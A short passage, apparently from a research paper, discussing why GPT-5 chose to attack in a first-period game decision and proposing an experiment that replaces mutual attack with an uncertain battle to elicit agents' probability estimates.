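Some of the decisions may not have depended on a probability. GPT-5 justified one first-period attack by writing that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". An agent that reasons this way would attack even if it thought its rival very unlikely to attack. To test the measures, a researcher could replace the outcome of a mutual attack with a battle that has a stated prize and cost but uncertain odds. The researcher could then use a copy of each agent's conversation to elicit its estimates of the chance that the rival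 attacks and the chance of winning if it does.
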